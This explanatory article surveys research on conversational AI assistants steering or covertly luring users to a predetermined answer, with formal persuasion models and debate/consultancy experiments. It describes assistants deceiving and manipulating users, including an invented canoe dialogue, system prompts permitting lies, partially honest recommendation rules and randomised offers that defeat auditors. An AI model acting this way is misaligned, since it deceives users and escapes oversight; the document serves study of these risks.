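# How conversational AI can lead users to a predetermined answer, and whether conversation protects them

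## What it means for an assistant to lead a user to an answer

Conversational AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. People consult them about health, money, work, politics and shopping, mostly on matters they don't know well. An assistant may lead its user to one particular answer because somebody instructed it to, paid for that result, or trained it in a way that had this effect. Researchers study how often users end up at that answer, and whether being able to question the assistant and come back to it protects them.

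Suppose a user is asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a floating canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. The user is confident, correctly, that it falls, but the assistant has instructions to get the user to answer that it rises. The assistant starts with something easy to picture, that a rock put into water pushes the water up. The user objects that the canoe is now lighter and floats higher. The assistant agrees, but says that the canoe shifts only a little, while the whole rock is now under the surface. When the user says that the rock's weight must matter, the assistant answers that the weight is exactly why the rock sinks and displaces its full volume. A message or two later, the user switches to "rises".

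Much of what the assistant told the user was true, but it never addressed the fact that decides the question. A rock in a canoe makes the canoe displace water equal to the rock's weight, whereas a rock on the bottom displaces only its own volume. Because rock is denser than water, it displaces less water on the bottom, so the level falls. The dialogue is invented, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used the same question in quiz experiments in which advisers did talk people out of correct answers. When the researchers first tried their thirty questions on students without an adviser, only 19% got the canoe question right, the lowest score of the set.

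### Steering, luring and their neighbours

The target answer is the answer or option that the assistant is set to bring the user to, which in this example is "rises". A target answer need not be wrong. If the instructions had named "falls", the assistant would have argued for that, perhaps with the same compliments. Steering is anything an assistant does in conversation that makes the user more likely to end at the target answer, including arguing, flattering, choosing what to ask, and leaving out an alternative. Luring is steering by an assistant that presents itself as neutral help and hides that it has a target answer. The adviser in the canoe example does this, while a debating opponent who has announced a side only steers.

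A mediating assistant stands between the user and the options or sources, so it controls what the user sees, which questions the user has to answer, and in which order. A shopping assistant that shows four laptops out of four hundred has already steered the user a good deal before it argues for any of them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a system that people depend on for their options could even hold coercive power over them, by hiding results that don't suit its own objective.

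Persuasion overlaps with steering but is not the same thing. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Steering can be either kind of influence. An assistant can steer a user with good reasons, and a mediating assistant can steer without giving any reasons.

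Deception is usually defined as intending someone to believe something you think is false. Steering doesn't require deception. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a speaker who wants to keep you off a plane and truthfully tells you about recent crashes. Luring is closer to deception, because even if every claim about canoes were true, the user would still falsely believe that the adviser was impartial.

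Sycophancy is the opposite of steering, because a sycophantic assistant follows the user's view. If two users started with opposite answers, steering would pull both toward the same answer, while sycophancy would leave each with their original answer, possibly more confident in it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers and computer scientists have no agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues review the proposed definitions, organise the field around four criteria, and find problems with all four.

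In their usage, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Causal influence diagrams make this more exact by drawing arrows from the system's decisions, through features of the world, to the quantity that training maximises. If a path from decision to reward passes through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. For an assistant whose score depends on the user choosing "rises", the path runs from the message to the user's belief, then to their choice and the score. A system may never act on this incentive because of limited data or weak training, and it may also manipulate without the incentive by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

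The concept of intent is supposed to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They stress that this is not a claim about machine minds and that designers remain responsible. Several formal tests of intent require access to the system's internal model of the world, which researchers cannot simply read off a language model. A more practical approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Users can do a rough version of this check just by raising objections in conversation. If an assistant answers each new objection with a new reply but always arrives at "rises", that is better evidence of a fixed aim than any single message could be.

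Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if they do not. It is less clear exactly what must stay hidden. Few users know how an assistant reaches its outputs or how its developer trained it, so on a loose reading every assistant is covert. Under the definition of luring, an assistant is covert only if the user does not know that there is a target answer. A general warning does not give the user this knowledge. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct, which alerted them to possible errors but not to the fact that the adviser had been assigned a side.

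The remaining criterion, harm, is hard to apply without taking a position on what is good for people. Under one proposed counterfactual test, an action harms someone who would have been better off on balance without it. To use this test, a researcher needs to estimate what the user would otherwise have come to believe, and beliefs change for many good reasons. A program that orders maths exercises, for example, is designed to change what pupils believe. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harmful outcomes from harmful processes. Manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, even when the outcome is good. Honest advice can still end badly, as when someone recommends a nutritious meal for a child with an allergy nobody knew about. The definitions of steering and luring used here therefore don't assume harm, and showing that a user ended up worse off requires separate evidence in each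 case.

### Where a target answer comes from

The most obvious reason an assistant might lead a user to an answer is that it was instructed to. An operator, the company or person that deploys an assistant, can write a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and which the user normally never sees. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, this prompt told the model that its only goal was for the user to select its answers. It allowed the model to lie, forbade it to change sides, and asked it to build rapport and respond directly to the user's concerns instead of repeating talking points. The quiz study *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a simpler instruction. A line marked as private, which the model's partner could not read, told the model to convince the partner of either the correct or the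 wrong answer, and the two versions differed by a single word.

A sponsor can pay to choose the answer an assistant leads users toward. Jones and colleagues name shopping and customer-service assistants as systems that might steer users toward particular products. The resulting prompt may look much like any other instruction, but someone outside the conversation earns money each time the steering works.

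Nobody has to specify the target answer, though. Developers commonly refine language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and developers train a reward function to represent those preferences, then train the model to produce outputs that score well. Carroll and colleagues argue that without constraints such a system probably has an incentive to win approval by any means available. As a possible symptom, they mention that language models sound authoritative even when they are wrong, which may have fooled the people judging them. A model can win a user's agreement by adopting the user's view, which is sycophancy, or by persuading the user to accept the answer it has already given. In the second case, the model's first answer becomes the target, whether or not it is right.

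A bias that nobody intended can have a similar effect. Language models learn from human writing, including novels and other texts full of manipulation, which developers struggle to filter out because it is often subtle. If the same writing favors one brand or political position, the assistant may favor it too. This is a target answer only in a loose sense, since nobody chose it and it wouldn't appear in the system prompt, but that may make little difference to the user.

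### Three meanings of "interaction"

It seems reasonable to expect interaction to make a conversation safer than a leaflet, because the user can talk back. People use "interaction" to mean questioning within one conversation, repeated conversations with the same assistant, or contact with a source outside the conversation. Each could protect a user in a different way, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

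Questioning within a conversation could expose weak arguments, because anyone defending a falsehood has to keep up a story that the facts do not support, and each question may bring out a contradiction. Jones and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill among those who expected truth to have an advantage in argument. One question would have refuted the assistant's case about the canoe: what if the rock were the size of a marble and weighed as much as a person? In the canoe, such a rock would push the hull deep into the water, but on the bottom of the pool it would displace only a marble's volume. But the user has to think of this question, and a user who can do that has little need of the adviser. Conversation also helps the adviser, because the system can adjust its approach to what the user has just written. El-Sayed and colleagues give this as one reason why persuasion by generative AI carries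 new risks.

Repeated conversations could expose a bad adviser, even if no single argument looks bad. Earlier experiments described by Jones and colleagues offer some support, since people learned to rely less on poor human advisers without being told the right answers. When the task was to date historical events, advisers may have revealed their ignorance by giving a very wide range of years or a wildly wrong guess. Such clues are probably scarcer when the advice is fluent prose in favour of one of two options. Repetition also gives the assistant more opportunity to influence the user. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that influence over a long exchange can proceed in steps too small to notice. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained to optimise over many steps can gain from gradual changes in a user that no single step could produce.

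An outside source could expose both a misleading argument and the adviser who made it. In the canoe example, the user could check the answer with a toy boat, a stone and a washing-up bowl. Experiments can provide such a check through ground-truth feedback, in which a source other than the adviser tells the user the correct answer. Jones and colleagues suspect that people get little of this feedback in everyday life. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, a failed job application has many possible causes besides the assistant's advice, and some historical or political disputes are never decisively settled. A mediating assistant adds a further problem, because it may have picked the source the user checks against.

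Studies can easily mix these meanings. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an assigned model about the same topic in four weekly sessions. In the opening rounds, they offered participants ready-made challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure. That design combines questioning with repetition. If users also heard the right answer after every session and grew more careful, repetition, feedback or both could explain the change. To separate the two, researchers have to give feedback to some users and withhold it from others.

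### How researchers measure steering

The basic method is to ask users the same question before and after the conversation. A change in their answers proves little by itself, since people may reconsider on their own or answer carelessly the second time, so researchers need a control group. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a study with 171 participants, compared how far opinions moved after conversations with a persuading model and after control conversations on other topics. To find out what conversation itself adds, researchers also need a comparison with a static message, which is a fixed text or hint that the user can read but not reply to.

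Persuader success is the share of conversations after which the user holds the adviser's assigned answer. It is most informative among users who began by disagreeing, because those who already agreed can count as successes even if the adviser had no effect. It also depends heavily on how sure users were, so Jones and colleagues compare it with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the user's confidence in the original answer before the conversation, from 0 (entirely unsure) to 1 (certain). A user with c = 0.2 would switch by chance 40% of the time, and a user with c = 0.95 only 2.5% of the time. A 40% success rate could therefore be due to chance among hesitant users but would be far above chance among confident ones.

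Confidence change measures how far a user's confidence shifts, whether or not their answer changes. Jones and colleagues place each user on a scale from −100, certain of the opposite answer, to +100, certain of the target answer, and halve the difference between the starting and ending positions. Suppose the canoe user begins 90% confident of "falls" and ends 60% confident of "rises". The user has moved from −90 to +60, which is 75 percentage points after halving. A second user who starts at the same place and ends at −10 still answers "falls", so the conversation is a failure under persuader success. But that user's confidence change is 40 points, and they might well switch answers in a later conversation.

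Truth advantage is how much more often an adviser succeeds when its target answer is true than when it is false. If an adviser succeeds equally often with both, users' questions are not protecting them from false answers. Even when the truth advantage is positive, false answers may still succeed most of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that, in their experiments, the true answer was also the one the language model would have given if asked neutrally. The apparent advantage of truth could therefore be an advantage of the model's default answer. Researchers cannot calculate truth advantage for contested opinions, which have no established correct answer.

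All these measures concern where the user ends up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also measures the process, using what it calls propensity, the extent to which the model shows manipulative behaviour, whether or not that behaviour works. The study also attaches real stakes to some tasks to observe decisions as well as stated beliefs, which matters because a person can report a new opinion and then not act on it. Carrillo and colleagues rely partly on asking participants how much the conversation had changed their views. That question is sensible for open persuasion but suits luring badly, because a user who has not noticed the steering cannot report it.

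## What formal models say about questioning an interested source

A formal model represents the user and the assistant as two players with specified aims, specified knowledge and a few permitted moves. Researchers can then prove how the exchange ends instead of estimating it from a sample of people. Real users don't behave exactly like these players, but the proofs show what a user would have to know or be able to do before questioning an interested source could protect them.

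### When the assistant asks the questions

In many consultations the assistant asks more questions than the user does. Someone looking for a restaurant may have to say whether they want a casual or a formal meal, and then how much they want to spend. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model each question as a split of the remaining options into groups. The user picks a group and the assistant splits it again, until the chosen group has only one option.

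The user starts out knowing nothing about the options. They learn the average value to them of the options in each group on offer, and choose the group with the highest average. They see the value of a single option only when the assistant presents it alone. The assistant knows what its operator gains from each option. As a benchmark, Banchio and colleagues consider an assistant that also knows exactly what each option is worth to the user.

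Suppose there are four laptops, worth 5.5, 2, 3 and 9 to the user, and a sponsor pays for sales of the first. The assistant asks whether the user would like that one or something else. The other three are worth 4.67 on average, which is less than 5.5, so the user takes the sponsor's laptop and never learns that one of the others is worth 9.

Whether the steering works depends on the order in which the assistant offers the laptops. If it starts with the second laptop, the user turns it down because it is worth 2 and the other three average 5.83. If the assistant then offers the sponsor's laptop, the user turns that down too, because the remaining two average 6, and ends up with the laptop worth 9. Ordinary sorting questions don't steer the user to the sponsor's laptop either. However the assistant divides the four laptops into two pairs, the user ends up with the best one. If it pairs 5.5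 with 9 and 2 with 3, for example, the user picks the first pair and then the laptop worth 9.

No sequence of questions can lead this user to a laptop worth 2 or 3, because both values are below 4.875, the average of all four laptops. Whenever the assistant splits a group, at least one part has an average at least as high as the whole group's, and the user always picks the part with the highest average. The average value of the remaining options therefore never falls, and when one laptop is left, that average is the laptop's own value.

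If the assistant knows the user's values, it can lead the user to any option worth at least the average of all the options with one question. It asks the user to choose between that option and all the others as a group. Removing an option of at least average value cannot raise the average of the rest, so the user chooses the single option. The model assumes that the user breaks ties in the assistant's favor.

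This gives the user some protection, though it can be very weak. If one of a hundred options is worth 100, another is worth 1.1 and the rest are worth nothing, the average is about 1.01, so a single question is enough to bring the user to the option worth 1.1. Banchio and colleagues prove that even a user who ends up with so little never wishes they had picked a different group earlier, because each new question includes something at least as good as the average of the group they chose before.

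An assistant that does not know the user's values has a harder task. Banchio and colleagues measure its success as a share of what it would have earned with full knowledge, and look at the user for whom that share is smallest. By this measure, a fixed order of offers can fail almost completely. Suppose the first three laptops each earn the operator 100, the fourth earns 1, and the assistant always offers the first laptop first. A user values the fourth laptop at 1, the second at one third, and the others at nothing. This user would have accepted the second laptop as the opening offer, because its value equals the average of all four. But once the user has rejected the first laptop, the average of the other three is four ninths, so the user also rejects the second and the operator earns 1 instead of 100.

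If the assistant instead opens with one of the three lucrative laptops at random, it picks the right one a third of the time against this user, and the operator earns 34 on average. In general, the best random policy guarantees at least 1/(n−1) of the full-knowledge payoff, where n is the number of options, and no policy can guarantee a larger share for every set of payoffs. The share can be higher for particular payoffs. If the four laptops earned 100, 50, 20 and 10, the assistant would follow the paper's formula by opening with the first 49% of the time, the second 43% and the third 8%, which guarantees 54% of the full-knowledge payoff.

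With a hundred options, the general guarantee falls to about 1%, but that figure is for the least favourable possible user. An assistant that has read a few messages about someone's budget and habits can do much better. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, and he argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. This makes an assistant harder to audit. An auditor who repeats a request and gets a different first recommendation each time might conclude that the assistant has no favourites, even though random variation is the best way for it to serve the operator.

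The result depends on a passive user who picks the best-looking group each time, doesn't wonder why the assistant grouped the options that way, and can't ask questions. If the laptop buyer could ask for the best of the other three and get a truthful reply, the steering would fail. Banchio and colleagues present the work as a theoretical exercise and note that the operator's aim might be good, such as exposing people to a range of sources.

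In their extensions, an assistant that can hide options does best by showing only the most profitable one if the user doesn't know the others exist and has nowhere else to go. If the user has an alternative of unknown value elsewhere, the assistant risks losing them. For example, a buyer who could get a laptop worth 6 from another shop would leave if offered a choice between 5.5 and an average of 4.67. To reduce that risk, the best policy sometimes lists several options, and it never permanently hides any.

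### A rational user who knows the rule

The user in the laptop model is easy to steer because they don't think about the assistant's motives. By contrast, the listener in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) reasons perfectly, knows what the speaker wants, and knows the exact rule the speaker uses to turn facts into messages. The speaker chooses this rule in advance and cannot break it. In the paper's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge to convict, but the same calculation applies to an assistant with a target answer.

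Say that the user gives the target answer a 30% chance of being right, and will accept it if it seems at least as likely to be right as wrong. With no advice, the user never accepts it. If the assistant always told the truth, the user would accept it 30% of the time. The assistant can do better with a rule that is only partly honest. Whenever the target answer is right, it recommends that answer. When the target answer is wrong, it admits this four times out of seven and recommends the answer anyway the other three times. In a hundred cases the rule gives these results:

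| | Assistant recommends the target answer | Assistant advises against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer is right | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Target answer is wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A user who hears a recommendation knows that it is correct in 30 cases out of 60, which is just enough for them to accept it. The user therefore accepts the target answer 60% of the time, even though they know that it is right only 30% of the time and that somebody designed the rule to produce this result.

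The user gains nothing from the advice. Without the assistant, they would have rejected the target answer every time and been right in 70 cases. With it, they are right in all 40 cases where they reject the answer and in 30 of the 60 where they accept it, again 70 in total. An honest assistant would have made them right every time.

The assistant cannot push acceptance above 60% with any other rule. A rational listener's beliefs after the message, averaged over all the messages they might hear, must equal their starting belief, which is 30% here. The listener accepts only when their belief is at least 50%, so they can accept in at most 30/50, or 60%, of cases.

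Kamenica and Gentzkow's speaker sends a single message, but the same arithmetic applies to a conversation, because a finished transcript is one long message from the user's point of view. However long it runs, the assistant cannot persuade this user more than 60% of the time. The user's questions don't necessarily lower that figure either. A fixed rule can cover the follow-up replies as well as the opening recommendation, and it can prescribe the same replies in the 30 cases where the recommendation is right and the 30 where it is wrong. If the user asks whether the assistant is sure, it says yes in all 60. If they ask for reasons, it gives reasons that sound equally good in all 60. A rational user learns nothing from a reply that would have been the same either way, so their belief stays at 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker with the best possible rule never benefits from revealing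 more, whichever message they have already sent.

By contrast, even a little evidence from a source other than the assistant helps, because a recommendation leaves the user exactly undecided. Suppose the user has their own test, which is right 60% of the time. If they follow it whenever the assistant recommends the target answer, they will be right in 36 of those 60 cases instead of 30, and in 76 cases overall.

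An assistant that anticipated the test would change its rule, and the user would do better still. For the user to accept a recommendation even after an unfavourable test result, the assistant's recommendations must be right at least 60% of the time, so it can make only 20 false recommendations alongside the 30 true ones. Acceptance falls to 50%, and the user is right in 80 cases out of 100. Under the new rule the test never changes the user's decision, but it leads the assistant to make fewer false recommendations.

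One objection to the model is that no user knows an assistant's reporting rule. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which extends the model to conversations of many rounds, offers a partial defence. It argues that a company fixes a language model's parameters when it deploys the model, and so in effect commits to a way of responding, which users can learn from the model's past answers to them and others. But users can learn from those answers how often recommendations were false only if someone later found out the truth. The paper also allows the user to hold information that the AI lacks, such as a patient's knowledge of their symptoms. Conversation then has an ordinary use, because the AI needs those facts to give advice that fits the user's situation.

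The formal model assumes the user knows that the assistant has an interest in the answer, and luring removes that knowledge. Someone who takes the assistant for neutral help has no reason to discount its recommendations, and if they believe all of them, the assistant can succeed every time by always recommending the target answer. The 60% is therefore a ceiling only for a well-informed and perfectly rational user. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker cannot gain more from such a user under any other form of communication. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* finds that messages persuade less when a speaker might tamper with the report, because a rational listener stops taking them at face value. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its targets in real life, limited rationality may be part of the explanation.

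### What silence tells a sceptical listener

Questions are more effective if the assistant cannot lie about certain facts. It cannot lie about a laptop's battery life, for example, because the buyer can look it up or time it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study speakers whose claims the listener can verify, so they may leave things out but cannot state anything false.

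The basic argument is that a buyer can infer bad news from a seller's silence. Suppose laptop batteries come in five grades, from 1 to 5, all equally common, and the assistant knows the grade of the laptop it is selling. A buyer who hears nothing about the battery might assume an average grade of 3, so an assistant selling a laptop of grade 4 or 5 would do better by mentioning the grade. Once buyers realise this, silence implies a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, and an assistant selling a 3 does better by mentioning it too. Silence then implies a 1 or 2, which makes a 2 worth mentioning. Only sellers of the worst laptops now have nothing to gain by mentioning the grade, so the buyer can read silence as a grade of 1. One well-aimed question is therefore enough, even without a competing adviser, provided the buyer treats an evasive answer as the worst possible answer.

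Milgrom and Roberts make demanding assumptions about the listener, who must reason strategically, know which facts are relevant, and know what the speaker wants. The user in the canoe example could have confirmed every true statement the assistant made and still have answered wrongly, because someone who doesn't know which fact decides the question will not notice that it is missing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the everyday example of a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's lifetime costs, where the buyer has to think of the charts the salesman did not bring.

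The listener must also be confident that the speaker knows the fact. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that speakers no longer tell the full truth when the listener is unsure what they know, since a silent speaker could simply be uninformed. Users of language models are constantly in this position. If an assistant says it has no reliable figures on a laptop's battery life, it may be evading the question or may not know. A user who also believes the assistant is neutral will almost certainly assume it doesn't know, and will not take the missing figures as a sign that the battery is poor.

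A second source can make up for some of what the user doesn't know. If one assistant works for the laptop's maker and another for its main rival, the rival's assistant has good reason to mention the bad battery, so the user doesn't have to think to ask about it. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. They also find that competition is not enough in general. Two assistants that both earn more from expensive laptops could argue about brands without either mentioning that a cheap one would do.

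Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, likewise find that a biased expert withholds substantial information from a decision maker who consults nobody else. Collina and colleagues work out how much a set of biased advisers can achieve together. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI favours effective treatments but is also biased toward one company's drugs, and each drug has a single manufacturer. If every manufacturer has its own AI, the biases cancel out and the average of the AIs' aims matches the doctor's. More generally, the theory requires that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's.

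Under this condition, the doctor does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser. Suppose the companies had settled on ways of answering that left the doctor worse off than honest advice would. Any one of them could switch to full honesty, and the doctor would then make the best decision, whichever company switched. The companies' average gain from that switch would equal the doctor's gain, so at least one company would profit by switching. This contradicts the assumption that they had settled. If the weighted average differs from the doctor's aim by at most ε, then by the same reasoning the doctor loses at most 2ε.

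The proof assumes that the doctor knows how each AI responds and makes the best possible use of all of them, and that a fully honest AI could convey everything the doctor needs to choose well. Consulting several AIs also doesn't remove a bias they all share. If every medical AI preferred prescribing medication to prescribing exercise, no way of weighting their advice would cancel that out. In another version of the model, the user tests all the AIs and then relies on the one that serves them best. This version needs fewer assumptions about what the AIs can convey, but the user must be able to measure how good the resulting decisions were.

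### Asking and checking

Computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which the questioner seems to be in a much weaker position. The adviser has unlimited computing power, follows no known rule and may lie in every reply, while the questioner has an ordinary computer and can make random choices. An honest adviser can convince the questioner of a true claim, but any adviser has at most a tiny chance of convincing them of a false one.

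The protocol for graph non-isomorphism is a standard example. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, like a railway map without place names. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same network drawn differently, so that rearranging the points of one produces the other. Suppose an adviser claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. With just 20 points each, there are about 2.4 quintillion possible rearrangements, too many for the questioner to check.

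The questioner can test the claim as follows:

1. They flip a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. They rearrange the points of that graph at random and send the result to the adviser.
3. They ask which of the two original graphs it came from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip and a new rearrangement, and reject the claim if the adviser ever gives the wrong answer.

If the two graphs are different, the adviser can find the correct answer every time. If they are the same network, the rearranged graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an adviser with unlimited computing power can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The chance that a false claim passes 20 rounds is therefore 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

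The questioner understands the graphs no better than before, and the questions are simple and repetitive. They work because the questioner already knows the correct reply, and the adviser can work it out only if its claim about the graphs is true. If the adviser could see the coin, it would pass all 20 rounds even with a false claim.

Asking an assistant a question is different from checking its reply. A user who asks why the water level rises has to judge how convincing the explanation sounds, and a persuasive assistant is good at sounding convincing. A user who checks compares the reply with something the assistant does not control, such as a secret coin flip, a document or a measurement. Asking and checking can look the same in a transcript. For example, "How long does the battery last?" is a check only if the user has timed the battery.

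Checking an assistant on arbitrary facts is not enough to protect the user. The assistant could tell the truth about everything the user is likely to know and deceive them only about the target answer, and a few successful checks would make the user trust it more. The graph protocol avoids this problem because every test depends directly on the disputed claim, so an assistant cannot reliably pass unless the claim is true.

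### From proofs to human judges

Interactive proofs also work beyond puzzles about graphs. The theorem IP = PSPACE, cited in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), implies that an ordinary computer can check a very wide range of claims, including ones it could never work out for itself, by questioning a more powerful computer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei adapted this idea to human judges in *AI safety via debate* (2018), proposing that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which has won. The person relies on each system's incentive to find the other's mistakes, rather than on the secret coin.

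A long sum shows how debate could help a judge with very little time. One debater gives a total for a list of about a million numbers. The opponent says the total is wrong, so the first debater has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must also be false (or the two don't add up to the total, which the judge can see). The opponent points to a false subtotal, the first debater splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can check against the list.

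Irving and colleagues argued, by analogy with complexity theory, that a judge with limited computing power could correctly decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take impossibly long. In their theory, judges have limited computing power but make no errors. They acknowledged that significant research was needed to learn whether debate works with human judges, who may, for instance, be biased on moral questions.

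The debaters in the theory are also unrealistic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side in the original proposal might need an exponential number of computing steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. *How to Avoid Debate* studies a single adviser instead, which is closer to one person using an assistant, and looks for efficient proofs in which some steps rely on answers from an outside authority.

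The main objection is that people can't check everyday arguments in this way. A sum breaks down into parts that are definitely right or wrong, and a false total guarantees a false part that someone can point to. The steps of an argument about diet or rent control are usually vague or only probable, and the judge may be wrong about the last one. Even in more technical disputes, a dishonest debater can exploit the obfuscated arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes this as the debater on the wrong side producing a long, complicated chain of reasoning that the other debater has no short and simple way to rebut. Knowing that the chain contains a flaw doesn't help the judge find it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an experiment with human judges and argues, in partial reply, that debate can remain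 useful without settling every question, as long as judges avoid being confidently wrong about the ones it leaves open.

A user working alone can sometimes use the secret coin trick. Someone who suspects that a shopping assistant favours one brand could copy the specifications of two laptops into a new conversation, remove the names, shuffle the order and ask which is better. The assistant may then be unable to tell which laptop is which, though the user still can. If its preference changes once the names are gone, the name was probably influencing the recommendation. The test fails if the assistant recognises the sponsor's laptop from its specifications. A consistent answer shows only that the assistant is not going by the name. It could still be giving too much weight to features that the sponsor's laptops have, and the user would need to know which features matter to notice that.

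## Experiments in which a judge questions an adviser with an assigned answer

Real conversations rarely include anything like a secret coin, and few users reason as well as the listeners in these models. To test how well ordinary questioning works, researchers have asked judges to find the right answer by questioning an adviser who may be arguing for the wrong one. Most of these experiments use a short story that the adviser can read and the judge can't.

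### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, the judge sees a question about a story and two possible answers. In one transcript from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge has to decide whether a family travelling through space are missionaries who want to colonise new planets or are making the trip for money. The researchers assign one answer to the adviser, called the consultant, and half the time they assign the wrong one. In the usual version, the consultant argues for that answer over several rounds and the judge asks questions in between. The judge then gives a probability for each answer, such as 70% for missionaries and 30% for money, and the more probable answer counts as the judge's decision.

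The consultant can quote from the story, and software marks every quotation that matches the text word for word. The mark shows that the words are genuine, but not what the consultant has left out. In the transcript about the family, one side quotes a plan to have many children and build up a community, and the other quotes a grandfather who boasts of making a hundred million dollars. A consultant arguing for money could leave out the plan, and the judge would have to think to ask about it.

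In debate, a second adviser who has read the same story argues for the other answer and can criticise the first adviser's case. In both set-ups the judge knows that an adviser may be arguing for a wrong answer, so the experiments test steering but not luring.

### Human advisers and early AI advisers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports a 2023 experiment at New York University in which skilled people stood in for future AI advisers. Twelve of the 19 participants came from the university's debate team. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got the questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. A consultant could write up to 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 characters of quotation, and each debater could write half as much. The judge decided when to stop.

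Judges were right 74% of the time with one human consultant and 84% of the time with two human debaters. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, since nearly all the judges started out undecided. If about half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted true answers about 88% of the time. The truth advantage would then be 48 percentage points, but most of the benefit came from believing honest consultants, and questioning dishonest ones reduced errors by only about ten points.

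Overconfidence also hurt the judges' scores. Each score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who asked nothing and gave each answer 50% would score −1, while one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer would score about −3.3 before the penalty. Judges who questioned a human consultant averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by asking nothing and giving each answer 50%. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89 and used fewer rounds.

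The same experiment found that GPT-4, then a leading language model, was bad at defending falsehoods. It convinced judges 74% of the time when its answer was true and only 13% of the time when it was false. Judges could catch a consultant in a clumsy lie, but they could never be completely sure that an honest one was telling the truth. Adding a second copy of GPT-4 to argue the other side didn't help. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. The researchers thought that its training to be helpful and honest might have made it a poor liar, and that better instructions might have made it more persuasive.

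The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that a second adviser helps. The researchers began collecting debates in February but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. They ran further checks to account for such differences.

### Why judges miss the evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger experiment with AI advisers that argued better. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo tended to give up when it had to defend a false answer, so the researchers reworked its instructions to make this rarer. In the main test, 21 paid judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions, without learning whether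 they were right.

These judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers in both experiments.

| Experiment | Judges | Advisers | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 74% | 84% |
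| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

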